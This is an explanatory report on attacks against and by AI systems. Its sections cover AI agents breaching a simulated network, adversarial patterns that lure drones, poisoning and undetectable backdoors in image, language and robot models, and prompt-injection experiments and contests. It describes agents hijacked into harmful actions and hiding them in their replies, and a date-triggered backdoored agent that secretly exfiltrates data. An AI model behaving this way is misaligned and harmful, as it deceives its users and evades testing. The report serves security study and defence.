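An early security review can find serious problems before a red team tests a system. In October 2025 Reuters reported that an internal memo, written the month before by the US Army's chief technology officer, rated a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) "very high risk". NGC2 is a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril was building it with Palantir, Microsoft and smaller companies.

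Any authorised user could open all of the network's applications and data, whatever their security clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. An intruder with one stolen account could therefore have seen everything and left no record. The Army had also not assessed the security of some third-party applications. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 flaws awaiting assessment.

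The Army's chief information officer replied that the memo was part of the normal process of finding and dealing with vulnerabilities. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot of the programme, and Palantir said that reviewers had found no vulnerabilities in its own platform. These replies do not contradict the memo, because a prototype can be insecure in September and more secure by October, and Palantir's statement does not rule out the faults in access control and in other companies' applications. The memo is good evidence about the early prototype, but judging any later version would require a new assessment.

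### An AI model takes over a test network

Red teams are scarce and expensive, which limits how many systems they can attack. AI agents might do some of the same work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests this ability on simulated company networks. AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier simulation of a weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

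AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. It has separate sections for office work, management and research, and its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Unlike in the earlier simulation, the designers planted no route for the attacker to find.

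The AI agent started on a computer connected to the network, with no passwords and no internet access. It had to obtain the data that would give it an administrator's control over the research section. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. A technical fault cut short one further GPT-6 Astra run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

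Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 78 percent, since 0.78¹² is roughly 0.05. Even that would be far above the 3 in 10 that Mythos Preview achieved on the easier network in April.

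Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one:

- AISI had disabled the safeguards that are meant to stop the public versions of the models from helping with cyberattacks.
- The network had automatic protection software, but no security staff were watching it or responding to alerts.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation. The software also lacked the latest patches.
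- A mistake in a router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected servers directly.

The router mistake matters most for interpreting the result because it let the models skip breaking into the network's outer computers. The test therefore shows what they can do once they are inside. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this starting point as "assumed compromise". Weapons officials complained in 2018 that their testers had also started with inside access. AISI plans to correct the mistake and run future tests from both outside and inside the network.

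The simulated network was also smaller than most real ones and had no cloud services, old equipment or real users, which could make it easier or harder to attack. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

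### What the attack cost

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the $168 is based on OpenAI's public prices for using the model. That figure leaves out the cost of gaining initial access, getting around the safeguards and using whatever the attacker steals.

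The figure also assumes that nearly every attempt works. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker who keeps trying will spend c/p on average for each success. If alert defenders stopped 19 out of 20 attempts, p would be 0.05, and at $168 an attempt, one success would cost $3,360 on average. That is still cheap for control of a company's research network. Cost would no longer deter many attackers, so defenders would have to rely more on detection. The formula ignores the chance that each failed attempt gives them to notice the intruder and close the way in.

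The safeguards protect only models that stay on their developers' servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they trail the best models by four to six months. In 2025, AISI estimated the gap at six to ten months.

AISI tested an office network, so its result does not show that an AI agent could take over a missile or a drone. The result is still relevant to weapons because they also use commercial software, and many share networks with less protected systems. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch systems exposed to the internet within hours. Officials from one weapons programme told GAO in 2018 that they were supposed to apply patches within 21 days, but that fully testing a single patch could take months.

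## Laboratory attacks on image recognition and training data

The AI agents in AISI's test were the attackers, but AI models can also be the target. Most public knowledge about attacking them comes from laboratories, where researchers choose the model, the pictures and the conditions. A laboratory success rate therefore depends on the set-up as much as on the attack.

### How a tiny change misleads a model

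A picture reaches an image-recognition model as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. The model turns them into a score for each possible label and reports the label with the highest score. To build an adversarial example, the attacker leaves the model alone and searches for a small change to the picture that makes the model's error as large as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

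Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, f the model and δ the change. L measures the model's error, and ε limits how much any one pixel may change. Without the limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a tank with a picture of a cow.

A simplified example shows why small changes to an image can be enough to fool a model. The model decides whether a four-pixel picture shows a tank. It multiplies each pixel's brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A total above zero means "tank". With ε = 0.06, the attacker lowers the total by darkening pixels with positive weights by 0.06 and brightening those with negative weights by the same amount.

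| Pixel | Weight | Original brightness | Altered brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| **Total score** | | **0.30 (tank)** | **−0.06 (not a tank)** |

No pixel changed by more than 6 percent of the full range, but every change lowered the total, which fell by 0.06 × (2 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 0.36. The effect grows with the size of the picture. If a picture has n pixels, every weight has the same size w, and each pixel can change by up to ε, the attacker can move the total by ε·w·n. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and moves the total by about ε·w·√n. For a picture of 320 by 320 pixels, the attacker's change moves the total about 320 times as far as noise does. A model that works well on grainy images can still fail on a change too faint for a person to see.

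Real models are not simple sums, but they behave roughly like them when the input changes very slightly. Sen (2026), in *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence*, names two standard methods that rely on this. The fast gradient sign method, from 2015, calculates how the error responds to each pixel, then changes every pixel at once in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent, from 2018, repeats this in smaller steps.

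Both methods need access to the model's internal weights, which researchers call white-box access. An attacker without the weights can design the change on a similar model, and it sometimes also works on the target. In war, the attacker may be able to capture the model itself, as Russian engineers say they did with the Hornet drone's software.

### What a printed pattern has to survive

An enemy who could change individual pixels inside a drone's camera would already have broken into the drone. Outsiders have to put their pattern on something the camera will see, and they can't control the camera's distance or angle, or the lighting. A pattern that relies on exact pixel values stops working when any of these change.

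Designers deal with this by optimising the pattern for many simulated views at once. They look for the pattern A with the greatest average error over random views T:

maximise the average of L(f(T(A)), y) over T

Suppose one pattern misleads the model in 95 percent of views from straight ahead but only 10 percent of views from the side, while another misleads it in 70 percent of views from either direction. If both directions are equally common, the first pattern averages 52.5 percent and the second 70 percent, so the method selects the second, even though the first works better from straight ahead.

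Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *FlyTrap* to design a patterned umbrella. In their simulations they tilted it by up to 5 degrees, rotated it by up to 20, and varied the noise, brightness, contrast and colour. They also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which are hard to reproduce in print.

### An umbrella that draws in a drone

Many consumer drones can follow a person. The owner selects someone on the screen, and a tracking model draws a box around that person in every new frame. The drone turns to keep the box centred, and moves forwards or backwards to keep it the same size. If the box shrinks, the software calculates that the person is moving away and flies the drone closer. An umbrella with a specially designed pattern can exploit this rule. When the person being followed opens it towards the drone, the pattern makes the model draw a much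 smaller box somewhere on the umbrella, so the drone flies closer.

An object of width s at distance d appears in the picture with a width of f·s/d, where f is the camera's focal length. Suppose the umbrella is λ times as wide as the person, and the false box covers a fraction r of the umbrella's width. The drone started at distance d₀ and stops when the box has regained its original size, at

d = λ · r · d₀

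If the umbrella is as wide as the person and the box covers half of it, a drone that started 12 metres away stops at 6 metres. The box has to keep shrinking to bring the drone closer. Xie and colleagues therefore optimised the pattern for a series of decreasing distances, which produced repeated, ever smaller shapes. As the camera gets closer, it picks up finer details and the model draws a smaller box.

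The researchers first tested the patterns on recorded video, against four tracking models whose weights they had. On a measure that averages results across easier and stricter definitions of success, an umbrella with the patterns scored 53.6 percent, and one printed with a picture of the person scored 36.0 percent. When both the person and the place were new, the scores fell to 34.0 and 12.6 percent, respectively.

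The team then printed the umbrellas and built a drone that ran the same models. For safety, someone carried the drone along the ground towards the umbrella, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres, and stopped when the box regained its original size. With the progressive pattern, tested on two of the four models, the drone always ended within half a metre of the umbrella. Without it, the drone never got that close with any model. The paper also reports that every run brought the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but this means less because some runs started closer than that.

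The last test used three drones as sold, whose tracking software the team had not seen. Each made ten flights.

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Within 9 m in 6 flights and within 6 m in 3, with no crashes |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | Crashed in 6 flights |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | Crashed in 8 flights |

Six successes in ten flights are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. In a separate demonstration, the team drew in a Mini 4 Pro and caught it with a net gun.

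Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern looked rather like a standing person and did not use the progressive design. The tests on recorded video may explain why. The progressive patterns scored 53.6 percent on the model they were designed for but only 4.0 percent on other models, while the simpler patterns fell less, from 33.9 to 13.1 percent. An attacker who doesn't know the model therefore loses much of the effect even before printing the pattern. How much printing weakens the attack is unclear, because the team measured success differently on video and in flight.

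This is hijacking by the definition used for other devices, because the drone flies where the attacker wants. The attacker may have a good reason, such as catching a stalker's drone. The attack only works on drones that follow a person, usually from within 20 metres, and the person has to keep the umbrella pointed at the drone. Unlike a sign that gives written orders to a drone's language model, it also needs a pattern that suits the tracking model.

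The target of a strike drone would want the drone's tracker to lose them or follow something else, because drawing the drone closer would not protect them. Xie and colleagues considered attacks that make a tracker lose or switch targets less useful, because an operator can select the target again. But an operator can't do that when the drone is relying on last-mile autonomy because its link is jammed, so the side that launched it might lose the drone.

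### Poisoned pictures of military vehicles

An attacker who can reach the training data does not have to find a weakness in the finished model, because they can create one. The usual way to plant a backdoor in an image-recognition model has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small coloured square, and a label that the trigger should produce, such as "truck".
2. They add the square to some of the training pictures and change the labels on those pictures to "truck".
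3. The developer trains the model on the whole collection. Since the square always appears with the label "truck", the model learns to connect them while it learns to recognise everything else.
4. The model passes its tests, because the test pictures don't contain the square. Later, the attacker puts the square on a tank, and the model reports a truck.

Some attackers make subtle changes to the pictures without changing the labels. These attacks are harder to spot because a person checking the collection would see nothing wrong with the labels.

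Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested in *AutoDetect* whether such attacks threaten military systems. They argued that many published attacks would not work there. Some require the attacker to add faint noise to the images given to the model in use, but armies protect their cameras and data against intruders. Others make the model fail on a whole class of objects even without a trigger, which ordinary testing would reveal. A printed patch attached to a tank avoids both problems.

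The point about noise is reasonable but assumes good security. GAO's testers got into several American weapons using default passwords, so an attacker may sometimes have more access than this argument allows for. But an intruder with that much access would usually have simpler ways to do harm.

Because no large public collection of military pictures existed, the team gathered 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They poisoned part of the training set with patches of nine sizes and retrained two common object detectors. The table shows the results for the newer detector, YOLOv10. Accuracy is the F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

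| Share of training pictures poisoned | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.9 |
| 20% | 5–10% | 88–92 |
| 30% | 17–39% | 80–86 |
| 40% | 37–50% | 65–77 |

The attacker had to poison a large share of the training data to get even moderate results, and by then the model's accuracy had dropped enough for a developer to notice. The success rates also overstate the patch's effect, because the poisoned models often labelled pictures without the patch as trucks at similar or higher rates. If a model mistakes 20 percent of tanks for trucks with or without the patch, the patch has no effect. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that the wrong labels in the training data probably caused most of the errors.

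They also built a tool, AutoDetect, that looks for poisoned pictures before training. It uses a program that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. Because the program learned from ordinary photographs, it reconstructs an artificial patch badly, so a small area with a large error suggests tampering. On the military pictures, the tool rated a randomly chosen poisoned picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

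AutoDetect was much worse at finding small patches, and its usual setting did no better than guessing on 10 by 10 pixel patches in 320 by 320 pixel pictures. The team doubted that such small patches could poison a model, but their results don't settle the question. With 30 percent of the pictures poisoned, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate of any size against YOLOv10, at 39 percent. That may be chance, since the rates varied widely with no clear pattern.

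The study is also limited because its pictures mostly show vehicles from the ground, although many military systems look down from the air, and because the researchers added the patches digitally. They say firm conclusions will require larger and more realistic image collections.

### Poisoning a language model with 250 documents

A public image collection may be small enough to inspect by hand, but the text used to train a large language model is not. Developers collect much of it from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters,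 the numbers a model learns during training.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random gibberish. After training, a poisoned model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

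The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Under the older assumption that an attacker needs 0.1 percent, an attack on the same model would have taken about 155,000 documents of that length. One person can easily write 250 web pages. The attacker still has to get them into the training data, but Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text.

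The trigger disables the model, which is the mildest result an attacker might want. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. In other experiments, they continued training an existing model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They also poisoned the later stage in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so that a trigger made the model comply. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Phrases similar to the trigger usually did not activate these backdoors, so a tester who guessed almost the right phrase would usually miss them.

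Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive realistic safety training, though further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also did not test whether planting more complicated behaviour, such as sending a user's files to a stranger, takes more documents.

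The military study needed to poison a number of pictures not far from this result, although they made up 20 to 40 percent of its collection. The collection was small, so 30 percent of it is at most about 440 pictures. These two studies don't show whether a few hundred poisoned pictures would also be enough in a much larger collection or whether their effect would be diluted, because Liezenga and colleagues varied the share of poisoned pictures but not the size of the collection.

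*SilentCall* (2026) shows that a trigger can make an AI agent act without any visible sign. Researchers trained the agent on pairs of conversations that were identical, except that one had a system date in 2026 and an extra step that sent data out. When the date is in 2026, the agent gives its user the same answer it otherwise would and also sends the data. A tester who checked the agent in 2025 without changing the date would have seen nothing wrong, however many questions they asked.

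### Poisoning robots through simulated practice

Robots need many examples of successful movements to learn from, and these are expensive to record. Some developers now generate more with a world model, an AI model that predicts what a robot would see next. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, showed that an attacker can exploit this by supplying recordings of a robot doing its job safely, with changes to the video too faint to see. A robot trained directly on these recordings would behave well, and the harm appears only when the developer feeds them to a world model to produce new examples.

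The researchers' first experiment used a world model that turns a starting picture and a written request into a video. The changes to the picture made the model follow the attacker's request instead of the developer's. For example, a developer might ask for a video of a robot putting a toy into a gift box and get a video of it putting in a bomb. The researchers made 20 attempts with each of nine dangerous objects. The table gives the average share of videos that showed the dangerous action.

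| Camera position | Vague request | Specific request | Vague request, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different from the model's training data | 42% | 26% | 1% |
| Same as in the model's training data | 15% | 4% | under 1% |

Success rates behind these averages varied widely by object, from zero for some to 100 percent for one. The model was easiest to mislead in unfamiliar situations. This helps the attacker, who makes the recordings and so can choose the camera position.

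The researchers could not complete this attack because the generated videos contained too many errors, such as objects appearing from nowhere, to train a working robot. They did complete a second attack in a much simpler setting, where a software agent practiced inside a world model and learned to move around a wall to a goal. They altered 5 percent of the starting pictures so that, when a trigger was present, the model's predictions broke down unless the agent chose the attacker's action. The agent learned to choose that action and ran into the bottom right corner whenever the trigger was present, but otherwise reached the goal as reliably as an unpoisoned agent.

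The experiments took place entirely in simulation, and the attacker had full access to the world model. A real attacker could plausibly get that access, because training such a model takes thousands of specialised chips, so most robot makers would probably download a public one. A simpler attack is to tamper with the finished software. Gong and colleagues list studies in which researchers hid a backdoor in a robot's downloaded model or in a package for ROS 2, a widely used robot software system.

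### A backdoor that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that it can be impossible for the buyer of a finished model to rule out a backdoor by testing it. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor, then charges loan applicants to tell them which insignificant digits of their application to change so that the model approves the loan.

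Their definition has two parts. One program trains the model and gives the attacker a secret key. Another takes any input, together with the key, and returns an almost identical input on which the model gives the opposite answer. Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test D that a computer can run in a reasonable time,

|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h̃) = 1]|

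is so small that it makes no practical difference. In other words, no feasible test responds differently to the two kinds of model.

The first construction works on any model. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a part to the model that looks for a valid signature in the input and changes the answer if it finds one. If the signature scheme is secure, a buyer who can only feed inputs to the model and read its answers cannot find even one input on which it answers differently from the original. Seeing inputs that trigger the change would not help the buyer make new ones.

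This guarantee doesn't cover a buyer who can read the model's weights. The second construction does, but only for simpler kinds of model, namely one based on random Fourier features and a network with a single hidden layer. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the initial random numbers. Even a buyer with the weights and the training data cannot detect the tampering, provided that certain mathematical problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), or about finding hidden groups in random networks, are as hard as specialists think. The proof does not extend to the large networks in today's drones and chatbots, but it gives reason to doubt that reading a model's weights is always enough to detect tampering.

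The theorem also means that a dishonest trainer could deliver a model that passes every test for robustness to adversarial examples, although each input has a nearby version that fools it. More training by the buyer does not reliably remove the backdoor, because the version based on digital signatures can survive it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process itself, including the source of its random numbers. That could work for a buyer who only rents computing power, but it is much harder for one who also depends on the trainer's expertise.

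Attackers who can only add material to someone else's training data have less power than the company in this example. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that they cannot hide a backdoor in the same way if they work only through the labels on the data. The model has to learn the trigger's rule from the poisoned examples, so a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger can learn the same rule by running the same training. The attacker cannot avoid this by choosing a rule too complicated for the defender to learn, because the model could not learn it either.

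Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple secret rule, the poisoned models recognised the trigger with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction reached 85 to 93 percent. With a cipher-like rule, both stayed at about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

The proof leaves the defender with a practical problem, because someone first has to collect examples of the trigger. Investigators might have some after an attack, but before one they may not know that there is a backdoor.

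### Scanning models for backdoors

Several projects in 2026 tried to find backdoors without such examples. In February, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced work towards a scanner for open-weight models. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise their poisoned training data and on their unusual attention patterns, which are how they weigh different parts of the input.

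*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models that researchers had poisoned to give a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner was less reliable on models that write insecure code when triggered, because their responses vary. It may also miss triggers that depend on context.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish the false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. Even a low rate can make most alarms false when poisoned models are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 downloadable models contain a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 1 percent of the clean ones. It would find about 9 of the 10 and also flag about 100 clean models, so more than nine out of ten alarms would be false.

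A different method looks for backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculates a statistic from the weights and uses it to rank every word or word fragment the model knows. Part of the trigger phrase ranked first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were planted in two small models. In eight models trained with a penalty to hide the trigger, it no longer ranked first overall, although it still did at one or more of the individual places Khilar examined. The perfect score came from fixed attacks, and the weaker result against these adaptive ones is a reason to discount it.

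*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for finding the triggers of backdoors in language models. One of the models it examined misbehaves when a prompt opens with a particular marker about deployment. The method's top suggestions were phrases on the same theme. None of them set off the backdoor, but they might still show a human investigator where to look.

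Defenders may not always need to find the trigger to detect a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple monitors of a model's internal activity could recognise, almost without error, that a backdoor was about to act. Researchers had built the models for these experiments, so the monitors may do worse on a backdoor designed to evade them.

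### Evidence from systems in use

Researchers planted the backdoors in all these experiments, so the results aren't evidence that anyone has poisoned a weapon, a phone or a robot in service. But attackers do have opportunities. Liezenga and colleagues write that developing military image recognition without public data or ready-made models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. The intruders who reached the servers of Russia's "1001" drone firmware also showed that attackers can have a route to a weapon's software in wartime. A successful poisoning might be hard to recognize, because a poisoned drone that misreads one tank looks much like one that made an ordinary mistake. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that there have been none.

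The same gap applies to the suspicion that Chinese developers have hidden backdoors in the open-weight models they publish. *SilentCall* shows that a downloadable agent could contain a backdoor, but the researchers put it there themselves. A developer who trains a model also has more control than someone who poisons public data, so Kaneko's proof would not necessarily help a defender. These are reasons to be cautious about any model from a developer the user doesn't trust, whatever the country.

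To prove that someone planted a backdoor, investigators would have to show that one phrase, date or image reliably produces harmful behaviour, that near-identical inputs do not, and that the behaviour is unlikely to be a side effect of ordinary training. Poor code or biased answers may make a model a bad choice for an army, but those faults alone do not prove a backdoor. A clean scan would not clear the developer either, because the best public scanner missed 5 of 41 models whose backdoors had not been designed to evade it.

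## Experiments and contests in hijacking AI agents

An attacker needs access to a model's training to plant a backdoor, but prompt injection only requires the model to read something the attacker wrote, such as an email, a web page or a roadside sign. Anyone can try prompt injection, so the evidence includes hundreds of thousands of attempts, some of them against products already on sale.

### Orders and outside text in one stream

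The model inside an AI agent can only produce text. When it writes a request in an agreed format, for example to open an inbox, the surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model continues from this longer input, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that agents generally have to combine the developer's trusted instructions with outside data in a single input. The input therefore mixes material from people with very different rights. Software can mark where each part begins, but the marks are part of the same input, and the model follows them only because it was trained to. The computers on a car's CAN bus have a similar problem, because a well-formed message carries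 no proof of who sent it.

In an invented example, Maya asks her phone assistant to summarise the day's email and put any appointments in her calendar. One email, a garden centre's newsletter, contains a sentence asking AI assistants to add a reminder to buy tulips on Friday. If the assistant follows that instruction, it adds a reminder Maya didn't request.

1. The assistant's software joins the developer's instructions, a list of tools and Maya's request into one text and passes it to the model.
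2. The model writes a request to open the inbox. The software opens it and adds the text of every email, including the newsletter, to the model's input.
3. The model calculates what to write next from the whole input. Maya asked for calendar entries, and the newsletter contains what looks like an instruction to make one, so the model may write a request to create the reminder.
4. The software checks that the assistant has permission to use the calendar. It does, because Maya gave it, and the software has no way of knowing that the idea came from a garden centre.
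5. The model writes Maya a summary of her mail, which may not mention the tulips.

Every part of the software worked as designed, so there is no faulty line of code to patch. The same steps could delete a meeting or forward a private message. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but training only makes models less likely to follow them, so researchers measure how often they do.

### From 11 to 81 percent

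CAISI examined how much that rate depends on the attacks a tester uses. It used AgentDojo, a set of tests from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. In each test, an agent doing an ordinary task comes across data that contains an instruction to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models tested with AgentDojo at that point.

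The strongest attack already in the test set worked 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK's AISI then developed new attacks for this model. They wrote the attacks using a random selection of office tasks and measured them on other office tasks, so an attack could not score well just by being fitted to the tasks used to write it. The strongest new attack worked 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need detailed knowledge of where the agent is working.

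Both measurements used the same model. The 11 percent figure measured its resistance to attacks that were already public, so a developer who relied on that figure would have badly underestimated the danger. The 81 percent figure is also limited, because it comes from attacks by skilled government testers on a model that is now two years old.

CAISI also warned against relying on averages. Attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average across five harmful tasks, but the rate varied by task. Making the agent download and run a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer, worked more often than most. Making it steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and email a ransom demand worked much less often. A low success rate is less reassuring for that task than for sending a harmless email.

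### A contest with 272,000 attempts

A few government testers can try only a limited number of ideas. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) analyses a public contest with 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes. The AI security company Gray Swan ran it with CAISI, AISI and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Participants attacked 13 models without knowing which was which.

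The contest had 41 scenarios. In each, the participant controlled part of an email, file, web page or other outside source that the agent would read while doing a job for its user. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the participant writes part of a marketing email in the inbox. The participant tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline.

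To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and conceal the attack in its final reply. A program first checked whether the agent had carried out the action. A second judge then scored the reply on whether it concealed the attack and, in some scenarios, on whether it misled the user about what the agent had done. Attacks had to pass both checks in 32 scenarios, only the action check in seven, and only the reply check in two. The concealment rule reflects the fact that most people read an agent's final answer and not the long record of steps behind it.

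Participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 of them (3.2 percent) succeeded. They submitted only about 68,000 for judging, and 12.8 percent of those succeeded. The lower figure is fairer because participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit, so most of the attempts they held back had probably failed.

At least one attack succeeded against every model. Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 percent, and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 percent. The success rate also varied by type of agent.

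| Type of agent | Scenarios | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uses tools such as email, shopping or home controls | 18 | 4.8% |
| Operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard | 8 | 3.1% |
| Writes and changes software | 15 | 2.5% |

The concealment rule makes these rates lower than the share of attempts in which an agent did something harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and its reply passed the second judge in about 53 percent of those, which gives the 8.5 percent. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about 24 percent of such replies passed, so its 0.5 percent implies that it carried out the harmful action in roughly 2 percent of attempts. An attacker who wants to wipe a disk or unlock a door can succeed even if the agent's reply reveals the action.

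More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi. Across the 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and resistance, which could have been due to chance. They attribute most of the difference in resistance to how each developer trains its models.

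The participants knew more than most real attackers would, because they could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That is reasonable given what the participants knew, but their time and skill were limited, and CAISI's experiment showed how much a concentrated effort against one model can achieve. Attacks over several turns may also work better. VentureBeat reported that the testing company Promptfoo got past the safety rules of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 4.3 percent of its basic tests and 78.5 percent of its multi-turn tests. Those were jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, so the figures can't be applied directly to prompt injection.

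### Attacks that work on many models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 2.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53 percent of the time against Qwen3 VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba. These rates are higher than in the contest because every attack had already worked at least once.

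The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models, whereas those that had beaten Qwen3 VL hardly ever worked on Opus. An attacker might therefore do best to practise on the most resistant model available, because attacks that work there will probably work on weaker ones. One family of attacks, which presented the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes in wording.

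CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks exploit weaknesses in how models in general follow instructions. A car buyer could avoid the flaw in Jeep's entertainment unit by choosing another make, but switching to another developer's model would offer less protection against an attack that works on nine models.

### What 0.5 percent a try means

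If attempts are independent, an attack that succeeds 0.5 percent of the time has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries (1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰). On this assumption, an attacker who emails 200 users of the same assistant would probably hijack it for at least one of them.

Real attempts are not independent, though, because some attacks and some situations are much more promising than others. In the contest, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario if they spread their efforts evenly. With an even spread and an independent 0.5 percent chance of success per attempt, about 7 scenarios should have ended without a success, but 24 did. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

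CAISI's experiment supports the same conclusion. Its staff repeated the attacks on the five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. If each try had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time.

This can help or hurt the attacker. Suppose one attack text in 100 works half the time on a certain model, and the other 99 never work. The average success rate is then 0.5 percent.

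- An attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 200 times has only about a 1 percent chance of success.
- An attacker who sends 200 different texts once each has about a 63 percent chance.
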